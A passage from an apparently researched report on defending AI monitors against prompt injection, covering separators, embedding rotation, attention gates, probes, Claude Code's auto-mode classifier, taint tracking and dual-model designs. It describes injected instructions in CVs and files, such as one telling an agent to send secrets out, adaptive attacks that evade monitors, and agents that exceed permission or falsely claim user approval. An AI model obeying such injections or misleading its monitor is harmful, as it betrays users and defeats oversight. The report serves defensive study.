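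Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests, but encoding reduced it badly because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4. A monitor that misread an encoded CV could return a wrong verdict even without an attacker.

The operator can choose a new random mark for every document, after the attacker has finished writing. If the mark has k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. The mark is therefore hard to forge, but it doesn't determine what the model does with marked words. Hines and colleagues compared the method to telephone signaling at frequencies uncommon in speech, which reduces accidental interference but not deliberate imitation. They wanted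 a separate channel for instructions but saw no straightforward way to build one into current models.

They also admitted that they did not clearly understand why marking helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation for one version, which inserted a marker into emails every eight characters. In its account, the markers worked mainly by splitting the phrases that trigger obedience into unfamiliar tokens, so the defense would probably work less well in some languages. If this is right, the markers made instructions harder to recognize but did little to indicate who had written them.

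### Reserved separators

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) set out to copy the prepared statement. They call the usual language-model interface unsafe by design because it takes a single string, and they propose one that takes a prompt and data separately. One of their examples is a program that scores CVs against a job's requirements.

StruQ's first part is an ordinary program that joins the prompt and the data with reserved tokens. It deletes any reserved tokens from the data and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one copy can create another. An applicant therefore cannot write the token that ends the CV and starts a new instruction. This part offers a guarantee, much like the byte counts in PostgreSQL's messages.

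In the second part, training, the researchers taught two small models that had learned only to continue text, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, to follow instructions. They left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to any separate data that came with an example, sometimes with imitation separators and a fake answer before it. The correct response always answered only the instruction in the prompt.

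Training reduced the highest success rate among hand-written attacks from 96% to no more than 2%, and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. But automated attacks optimized for each example still worked. They succeeded 9% of the time against Llama and 36% against Mistral when another language model searched for effective wording, and 58% and 56% when the attack could use the model's own weights. The reserved tokens fix where the CV begins and ends, but the text inside it can still affect whether the model behaves as it was trained to.

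*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separators but changed the training. For each injected input, it trained the model to prefer a response that answered the trusted instruction over one that answered the injected instruction. A program could make these examples by joining pieces of existing ones, so nobody had to label them. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) used the model's own answers as the two responses and varied where the injected instruction appeared, so that the model would learn fewer irrelevant patterns.

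### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* changes the network itself. A language model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Normally the word "approve" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the hospital's policy or from a CV. ASIDE keeps the table but rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. If E(w) is the embedding of token w, the network receives

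E(w) if w belongs to the instructions, and R E(w) if w belongs to the data.

The rotation R takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For a list of four numbers,

(3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2).

The new list has the same length as the old one, in the geometric sense, and is at right angles to it, because each pair adds a(−b) + ba = 0 to their dot product. The rotation also preserves the relationships among data tokens. For any two embeddings u and v,

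(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v,

so two words with similar meanings are as close together in the CV as they would be in the policy. This lets the network reuse much of what it already knows about words, and the rotation adds nothing that it has to learn from scratch. It doesn't move all the data to a region of its own, however, since a rotated word need not be at right angles to a different, unrotated one. The model still needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation signifies.

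The software that prepares the input tells the network which tokens to rotate. It supplies a second sequence, r, with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token, so the formula becomes

V(p, x) = f(t(p, x), r).

An applicant can put any words in the CV but cannot change their labels. The labels are therefore out-of-band signals in the full sense.

To measure separation, the researchers added an unrelated test instruction to the trusted instructions in some inputs and to the data in others. A model scores well if it follows the test instruction when it appears in the trusted instructions but not when it appears in the data. The researchers compared ASIDE with an ordinary network that used special separators and a prompt explaining them, and with ISE, an earlier design that adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding. All three had the same training, which contained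 no attacks. The table gives separation scores in percent for four of the six models.

| Model | Ordinary network | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

Mistral 7B had the largest gain, 44.1 points, but its score for carrying out legitimate instructions in the same test fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The researchers think this drop comes from a fragile measure, because the model did slightly better on a different test of usefulness. They also tried other angles on Qwen 3 8B and found that 90 degrees gave the best separation.

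ASIDE made attacks succeed less often but did not eliminate them. On one set of injections, the average success rate across the six models fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate barely changed, from 43.3% to 41.3%, even though a linear probe could tell instructions from data in that model with 100% accuracy from the first layer. The rotation does have some causal effect, because when the researchers gave injected words the unrotated embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often. But nothing forces the later layers to use the rotation to separate data from instructions, the way a database enforces the boundary of a slot.

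### Controlling what each attention head reads

A more recent design places the label where the network decides which words to use. In each layer, a language model updates a token's hidden state with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel, and earlier research found that some of them specialize in following instructions. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave each head a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that reduce the weight of tokens from a given source. If a head has a raw score sⱼ for token j, and gⱼ is its gate for that token's source, the token's weight is

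gⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ gₖ exp(sₖ).

Suppose an attention head gives equal scores to one word in the policy and one word in the CV, so each has a weight of 0.5. Gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text change the weights to about 0.91 for the policy word and 0.09 for the CV word. Other heads can still process the CV normally, so the model can still extract how many years the applicant has worked. As with ASIDE, the software supplies the trusted and untrusted labels from outside the text.

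The method trains only the gates, which have 18,432 parameters in gpt-oss-20b. SecAlign's latest recipe trains 38 million for the same model. Training fewer parameters seems to keep the model more useful, because training so many on a narrow set of examples can teach the model the wrong behavior. Given five worked examples before each hard multiple-choice question, Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 56.3% of the time without a defense, 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. The SecAlign version often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. An operator who illustrates a policy with sample cases would want to check for this error.

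Gates can also make a model worse at reporting an attack. In a test where gpt-oss-20b summarized emails and pointed out any injected instructions, the ordinary model flagged 11.03% of them and the gated model only 3.11%. A minority of the gates had learned to increase attention to untrusted text, and with only those switched on, the model flagged 28.20%. Every version followed the injected instruction in under 1% of cases, so resisting an instruction and reporting it seem to depend partly on different attention heads. A hospital that wants to reject any CV containing hidden instructions needs a monitor that does both.

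### Attackers who adapt

Most early tests used fixed attacks, written without regard to the particular defense. *SecOPD* (2026) calls such attacks weak and concludes that the tests overestimated how robust the defenses were. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks.

Meta-SecAlign had the same weakness, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, traced part of it to the formula used in training. Let x be a harmless input and x′ the same input with an injected instruction. Let y⁺ be the response to the trusted instruction and y⁻ the response to the injected one. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model, Meta-SecAlign's training reduces

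−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′)] ).

β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to give the good response and less likely to give the bad one. But the formula measures both changes against the original model's behavior on x′, which discourages the new model from moving far from that behavior. This is a poor standard because the original model follows injected instructions.

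An ideal model would respond to x′ exactly as the original model responds to x. SecPO therefore changes the formula only by replacing π₀(y | x′) with π₀(y | x) in both fractions. Chen and colleagues also strengthened the training attacks. A second language model refined each injected instruction over up to 240 attempts against the current version of a small Llama model, and the researchers then reused the results to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

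The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on this model and on the gpt-oss-20b models that Shilov and colleagues tested. It gives the highest success rate among the adaptive attacks that did not need access to the model's weights.

| Model | Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b | SecAlign's latest recipe | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Attention gates | 0% | 10% |
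| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 98.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.9% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecPO | 1.8% | 13.3% |

The two groups faced different attacks, so the 10% and the 13.3% are not comparable. SecPO's 13.3% on Qwen already accounts for repeated attempts, because two of the three adaptive attacks made up to 800 attempts on each example and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The fixed attacks on gpt-oss-20b could not distinguish an undefended model from the best-defended one.

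An attacker with access to the weights did better against the gates. The strongest such attack succeeded on half the examples, but it needed roughly three times as much computation as against the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite set of tests can establish security, because attackers can study a defense after its release.

Deleting suspicious passages before the model reads them has also had mixed results. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that judges passages by their relevance and tests it against an attack designed to evade it. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on a version of that set with longer documents. Such a filter may work poorly for a monitor, because a sentence about whether to approve the applicant is highly relevant to the monitor's task.

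Most of these tests measured whether an attacker could make a model do something unrelated to its task, whereas a nursing applicant wants a different answer to the hospital's own question. SecPO's tests include 481 cases closer to the applicant's, in which the injected instruction concerned the same subject as the trusted task. In one, the task was to diagnose a patient and the injected instruction was to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The attacks succeeded in 58.8% of these cases with no defense, 55.1% with Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% with SecPO.

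SecPO's ideal also needs an adjustment for monitors. It requires the same response to x′ as to x, ignoring the injected sentence. That is right if the hospital wants to disregard such sentences. If the hospital wants to reject applicants who include them, the correct verdicts on x′ and x may differ, and the training would teach the monitor to overlook the evidence.

### Putting the policy in the weights

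The hospital could instead remove the written policy from the input and train a classifier on old applications and its recruiters' decisions. The classifier's verdict would then be

V(x) = fₚ(x),

where the policy p has shaped the classifier's weights and does not appear in its input. The last layer has only two outputs, "approve" and "reject". The hospital has fixed the task, the policy and the possible answers before any new CV arrives, and the CV contains no written rule that competes with another written rule. This is the closest of the four approaches to a parameterized query, although the CV still determines which answer comes out, and it can be misleading without containing any instruction.

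A related system called Jatmo fine-tunes a separate language model for each task. Chen and colleagues report in the StruQ paper that Jatmo reduced the success rate of prompt injection to below 1%, but an operator has to train a new model for each task.

The hospital's classifier has the same problem whenever the policy changes. If the hospital began to require fluent Portuguese, the classifier would keep applying the old rule until someone retrained it. Its verdict would stay the same, so it would fail the hijacking test that changes the policy and keeps the CV fixed, even though nobody had attacked it.

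### Reading the verdict from activations

Training a whole classifier is not always necessary. A language model that reads a CV computes hidden states, also called activations, and a linear probe can turn them into a verdict. The probe calculates

z = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state and training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. The monitor flags the text if z is above a threshold. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the attacker cannot dictate the wording of the verdict. As Dong and colleagues note, OpenAI already has a classifier that reads activations to find requests on harmful topics, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier also uses them.

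In an August 2026 study, probes for injected instructions in tool results needed little training data. For Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909, and a probe trained only on English scored 0.940 on Chinese. When Qwen3-8B was run on other models' transcripts, its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes. An operator might therefore use a small open model to screen text for a closed one whose activations are not available.

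But the hidden state depends on the text, so it is more accurate to write

z(x) = w · h(x) + b.

The attacker cannot change w or b but can influence every number in h(x) by changing x. A caller could likewise get past guard action in Bell's telephone receivers without altering them.

Dong and colleagues ran two adaptive tests on two models. In one, a language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text until the agent obeyed it. The probes still detected this text easily, scoring 0.999 and 0.992. In the other test, which tried to suppress the signal directly, they scored 1.000 and 0.956. Neither attack used the probe's own score to guide its changes, which the researchers list as a limitation. The results show that an attack on the agent does not automatically defeat the probe, but they don't show how the probe would perform against someone who could test attacks against it.

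What the probes detect is also uncertain. The researchers compared their scores with 128 possible explanations, such as the model's apparent belief that prompt injection was a risk. That belief was not the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a belief that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. A probe that tracked directives might also flag the applicant who politely asked the hospital to count three years as a volunteer medic.

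A correct detection may not matter to the verdict, since a model often ignores the instructions it encounters. *BASIS* (2026) therefore uses two probes to predict both whether an injected instruction is present and whether it will work. This should reduce the number of harmless, failed injections that a monitor blocks. Neither kind of probe applies the hospital's policy. A probe that did would need training on the hospital's verdicts, which would make it as hard to update as any other classifier.

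### Keeping the rules in the prompt

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite arrangement in *AgentWatcher* because they wanted people to be able to inspect its decisions. They object that most detectors learn their criteria from examples, so nobody can read the rule behind a verdict. AgentWatcher monitors an agent that reads outside text, and it decides in two steps.

1. It measures which parts of the text received the most attention when the agent chose its latest action, and keeps those parts with some of the words around them.
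2. A language model reads the selected text with the user's task, the agent's action and a list of written rules. It gives a short explanation and a verdict, and copies out any injected instruction it finds.

An operator can edit the rules in plain English. One suggested rule allows instructions in an email from Alice if the user asked the agent to read Alice's email. Another treats text as an injection if it is meant to get the agent to promote a product. A probe with fixed weights would need new training to apply either rule.

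On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, two kinds of fixed attack each succeeded 22% of the time with no defense. AgentWatcher reduced those rates to 1% and 0%, and the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell only from 73% to 71%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as the monitor, the attack success rates were 7% and 5%. The comparison slightly favors AgentWatcher because Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned its model on 20,000 examples of this particular problem, so some of its skill is in the weights even though its rules are in the prompt.

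The selected text and the rules still reach that model in a single input, so the original flaw remains. The first step shortens the hostile text but, by design, keeps the part that influenced the agent most. Copying out the injected instruction also risks second-order injection if another model later reads it.

The value of flexibility depends on how often the policy changes. A hospital that has had the same requirements for a decade, a license and five years' experience, would lose little by training them into a classifier. A gaming forum that sees a new way of cheating every week would always be waiting for the classifier to be retrained, so it would probably have to keep its policy in writing.

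## What can a monitor judge without reading the untrusted text?

A monitor that never receives the untrusted text cannot follow instructions in it, just as a telephone exchange with no tone detectors on its trunks could not respond to a blue box. Whether the monitor can still work without the text depends on what it has to judge.

### Actions, sources and content

Suppose the hospital expands its screening program into an agent that reads applications, looks up nursing licenses and emails candidates. The hospital might want to use monitors to answer three kinds of questions about the agent's work.

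- Should the agent send this email? This is a judgment about an action. The monitor needs to know what the agent is about to do and what the hospital asked it to do.
- Did this license number come from the licensing board or from the applicant? This is a judgment about where information came from. Software can record the source when the information arrives, and the monitor can check the record.
- Does this CV show five years of nursing experience? This is a judgment about content, and no monitor can make it without reading the CV.

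Judging content is the only task that always requires a monitor to read the untrusted text. Judging an action sometimes requires reading part of the text, because an email to a permitted address can still contain something harmful.

When the monitor judges an action, its formula no longer includes the untrusted text x and becomes V(p, u, a), where p is the policy, u is the user's request and a is the agent's proposed action.

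### What auto mode's classifier reads

Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that people who see many requests stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes auto mode, in which a language model called the classifier decides instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode.

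Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review later, so many actions never reach the classifier. The classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its policy is a written template where users can list the places they trust, the actions to block and any exceptions. Because the policy is text, it still shares an input with the material the classifier judges, so Anthropic restricted that material.

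The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are requests to run a command or tool. Software removes the tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because hostile text usually enters through them. It also removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might use it to mislead the classifier, for example by falsely claiming that the user had already approved the action.

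Anthropic gives an example in which a file contains an instruction for the agent to post secrets to an outside address. Suppose the user has asked for an ordinary programming task.

1. The agent reads the file, which contains an instruction to send `.env` to a web address for "validation". A `.env` file typically holds passwords and access keys.
2. The agent follows the instruction and proposes a command that would send the secrets.
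3. The software passes the user's request and the proposed command to the classifier, but not the file.
4. The classifier blocks the command, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets to an outside address.

A more persuasive file would not have changed the verdict if it had led to the same command, because the classifier's input would have been identical.

The classifier did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorized when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested, because it needs the user's messages to recognize permission.

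### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single yes-or-no token and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same input again with written reasoning. It can allow the flagged action but cannot block one that the first stage let through, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on three sets of actions. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked, on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. It measured the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that the classifier let through, separately on the other two sets. One had 52 real "overeager" actions, where an agent was trying to help but exceeded its permission, and the other had 1,000 synthetic attempts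 at exfiltration (sending private data to an outsider).

| | False positives, real actions | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the sample has only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not clearly authorize overwriting the project's history.

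Consent was also the main difficulty in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agents' responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which the fixed rules allow. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the deliberately ambiguous requests. Removing hostile text cannot resolve that ambiguity, because it is in the user's own words.

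### The comparison with human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with the human approvals it would replace. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving the command did not run it.

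The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

This is good evidence that a classifier is better than a person clicking through dozens of requests, but weaker evidence about careful review of important work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. The commands were also obviously dangerous, unlike the ambiguous ones that Ji and colleagues tested, and the comparison did not measure how many harmless commands the classifier and the testers would each block. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes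 to live systems.

Evidence from real use suggests the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those approved manually contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

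The blogger Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### The channel that remains

The agent reads the untrusted text before it proposes an action. If g is the agent, then a = g(u, x), and the verdict is really

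V(p, u, g(u, x)).

The untrusted text x can still influence the classifier, but only by changing the agent's tool calls, which is a much narrower channel. An attacker who controls a web page cannot write an argument to the classifier directly, and has to get the agent to propose an action that does the intended harm and looks like something the user wanted.

The channel is still open, however. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent might also get past the classifier. Tool calls can also contain a lot of text, such as a script the agent has written, which the classifier has to read to work out what the script would do. Anthropic therefore added a separate filter that scans tool results, including any hostile text, and warns the agent about suspected injections. Claude Code also stops relying on the classifier after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits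 how often a hijacked agent can try to get past it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injection attacks. None of 720 attempts, from 72 scenarios with ten runs each, succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later that August an outside researcher demonstrated an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios and succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

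Removing tool results also has a drawback when nobody is attacking, because the classifier loses provenance, the record of where information came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name by looking up the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback in exchange for better protection from injection.

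Software can give the monitor some of the missing facts without showing it the untrusted text. The classifier now receives information about whether a code repository is public and about unsaved work that a command might destroy. After Anthropic added this context, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety organization, fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

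The design relies on the user's messages actually coming from the user. In a test of several defenses, *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode blocked some calls when the researchers put the instruction for them in the system prompt, but allowed every call when they put it in the user's message. That is roughly how permission should work, but it makes the label "user" very powerful, and the label can be misleading. When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request.

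### Rules that need no language model

An ordinary program can judge some actions by a fixed rule. Such a check is deterministic, meaning the same action always gets the same verdict. In Claude Code, a user can write a "deny" rule that blocks a particular tool or command. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, these rules apply before the classifier runs, so an attacker can't bypass them by writing text that misleads the classifier.

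Policies are hard to express in this form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written in English for Claude Code and measured what share its built-in controls could enforce. An automatic count gave 16.6%, but human labels suggested that the true share was much lower. A permission rule can match a command or a file's location, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the files contain.

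Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested how much deterministic rules can do when they are more specific. They assumed an attacker might completely control the agent's model, and put a small program between the model and its tools. The study used 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools for actions such as sending email and changing the settings of industrial equipment. They compared four versions of the program on 33 attack variants that would work with no defense.

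| What the program checks | Attack variants it would allow |
|---|---|
| Whether the task may use this tool at all | 27 |
| Also the details, such as the recipient of an email | 18 |
| The same details, with protection against disguised values | 6 |
| Whether the user's request authorizes this particular action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 |

The strictest version gives the agent a set of permissions for each task, much like the capabilities Hardy recommended for Tymshare's compiler. If the hospital asked its agent to invite one applicant to an interview, the agent could email that applicant but nobody else.

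The researchers then ran the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Under the strictest program, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attack episodes and the larger one in 84%, but the program let through only 2 and 12 of 156 attacks, respectively. These results depend less on the model's judgment than the classifier's results do, because a hijacked model still cannot give itself a new permission.

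In all 14 successful attacks, the agent had permission to write a report on a pressure reading, and the attack made it write a false one. In simulations with a fully compromised model, the attacks that still succeeded also included a permitted email with a phishing link in its text. The tool, the recipient and the file were all correct, so Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that stricter checks on such details could not have stopped these attacks. Their harm score is based on the tool used, not the content, so it rates a false report only 3 out of 10. At a real plant, a false pressure reading could do much more harm than that score suggests.

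The success rates are also low partly because the researchers gave the strictest program the same list of authorized actions that they used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A real operator would have to produce that list for every task and would sometimes get it wrong. In the simulation, when each rule had a one in five chance of being missing, average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10.

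### Following untrusted data through a system

Taint tracking is the tracking of untrusted data through a system, and it answers questions about where information came from. Software labels data as tainted when it arrives from outside, and anything computed from tainted data inherits the label. If T is 1 for tainted data and 0 for clean data, then a value made from b and c has

T(f(b, c)) = max(T(b), T(c)).

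Like ASIDE's labels, these are kept separate from the text, so an applicant cannot change them. A deterministic rule can then use them. For example, the hospital might let its agent change an applicant's license status using data from the licensing board, but require a person's approval if the data came from the CV.

Language models make this harder, because any word in the input might have influenced any word of the output. A cautious system has to treat everything the agent writes after reading one CV as tainted. Aljumaily and colleagues applied this rule to whole sessions, so once the agent had read untrusted material, even fairly minor actions, such as writing a file, needed human approval.

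In their simulation, adding this rule to the strictest program cut a compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and produced 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. The reduction came from a person reading the reports and emails that the program could not judge, so it depends on the assumption that this person notices 90% of violations at first and fewer as they tire. The researchers did not test taint tracking or human approval with a real model.

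Human approval was a poor substitute for the deterministic program. Without the program, a compromised model in the simulation could keep making requests until the reviewer made a mistake. It eventually carried out a severe action in every episode with the usual reviewer, and in 92.6% of episodes with a reviewer who never tired. Automatically refusing everything after the first request for approval reduced the rate with the usual reviewer to 17.3%.

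### Giving each checker fewer fields

A system with several monitors can show each one different material. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checks for applications that use one or more agents. Three local checkers run on the same small language model, and each receives only part of the record.

| What the checker looks for | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Injection by a user | The latest user message |
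| Injection in a tool result | Recent tool results, with the latest user message for context |
| A tool call the user did not intend | Recent history, the proposed calls and descriptions of the tools |

This applies least privilege to information. A hostile web page cannot influence the checker that reads only the user's message. The tool-call checker is less protected, because its history can include earlier tool results. The designers also kept the current call's details out of the fields that describe it. The checker can assess whether sending anything to a website fits the user's task, but is not meant to judge whether the address is authorized. Auto mode's design is nearly the opposite, since its classifier reads the full command but no tool results.

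MAS-Guard adds two kinds of check on messages between agents. Deterministic checks cover the sender, the receiver, the format and the tools an agent may use. Semantic checks use a language model to compare the message's content with a written description of each agent's role. Kachuee and colleagues switched these checks on and off in six sets of tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent.

| Checks switched on | Attack success rate |
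|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Deterministic only | 26.4% |
| Semantic only | 21.7% |
| Local checkers only | 7.8% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% |
| All | 4.8% |

MAS-Guard's deterministic checks did very little, although such checks stopped almost every attack in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues. The difference is probably due to how specific the rules were. MAS-Guard's rules mostly covered which agents could communicate and in what format, and many of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. The weakest program in the Aljumaily study, which checked only the choice of tool, also allowed most attacks.

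Kachuee and colleagues also tested a version of FIDES, an earlier system that tracks untrusted data and hides most of it from the model that plans the agent's actions. The planning model handles the hidden data through references. In two sets of tests with several agents, FIDES reduced attack success to 1.2% and 0.0%, compared with 11.0% and 5.0% for MAS-Guard. But it did little to stop attacks in a third set, where 39.3% still succeeded.

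In one set of attacks, the agent had to answer a factual question using a document from a search, and the document contained an irrelevant puzzle meant to make the model waste effort on reasoning. These attacks involved no forbidden action, and deterministic checks had almost no effect on them. MAS-Guard's local checkers, which read the documents, reduced the attacks' success rate from 34.5% to zero. FIDES also reached zero by hiding the documents, but the agent then answered only 49.1% of ordinary questions correctly, down from 81.3%.

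## If a monitor must read the text, how can the damage from a hijacked reader be limited?

No training method guarantees that the hospital's monitor will ignore every instruction in a CV, so the hospital should also plan for a hijacked reader, as OpenSSH's programmers planned for a hijacked child process. It can limit the damage by giving the model that reads the CV very little power. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. An applicant has no right to email other candidates or change hospital records, so a model reading the applicant's CV should not be able to do so either.

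### Two models with different powers

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that once a model has read untrusted text, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. One way to do this is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program carries information between them.

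If the quarantined model could send prose to the privileged one, that prose could contain an injected instruction. The program can prevent this by storing the quarantined model's answer in a variable that the privileged model can name but not read. The privileged model can then ask for an email to be sent to `$ADDRESS` without seeing the address. Alternatively, the program can accept only certain types of answer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimals, true or false, and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can express a new instruction.

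The hospital could screen CVs this way with a short program:

```
years = reader(cv, "Years of nursing experience?", 0 to 50)
licensed = board_confirms_license(applicant)
if licensed and years >= 5:
    invite(applicant)
else:
    reject(applicant)
```

The quarantined reader receives one CV and returns a number. The program discards any answer that isn't a number, looks up the license with the licensing board and applies the policy itself. A hijacked reader could return 7 instead of 2, but it could not invite an unlicensed applicant, email a stranger or lower the minimum.

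Jacob and colleagues built three agents with typed answers and compared them with undefended versions.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

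The bug-fixing agent lost the most because programmers describe bugs in prose, while its typed answers could include only details such as a category, a file and line numbers. The shopping agent needed much less detail. Its quarantined model turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the program used the median of each, so one hijacked review among many had little effect. Jacob and colleagues note that their method does not stop an attacker from misleading the quarantined model about the facts.

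The dual-model pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Each restricts the agent in a different way but still leaves the attacker some options.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Change which listed action it picks, if the request itself is hostile |
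| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Corrupt the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Corrupt the quarantined model's answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anything reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the program uses |
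| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before later steps | Influence whatever the model extracted before the deletion |

One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies is a CV-screening assistant. If a single model reads all the CVs together, one applicant can tell it to disregard anyone who worked for a particular company. With a separate reader for each CV, applicants can raise their own scores but cannot affect anyone else's. The researchers point out that an applicant could also get a higher score by sending a particularly good-looking CV.

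### CaMeL

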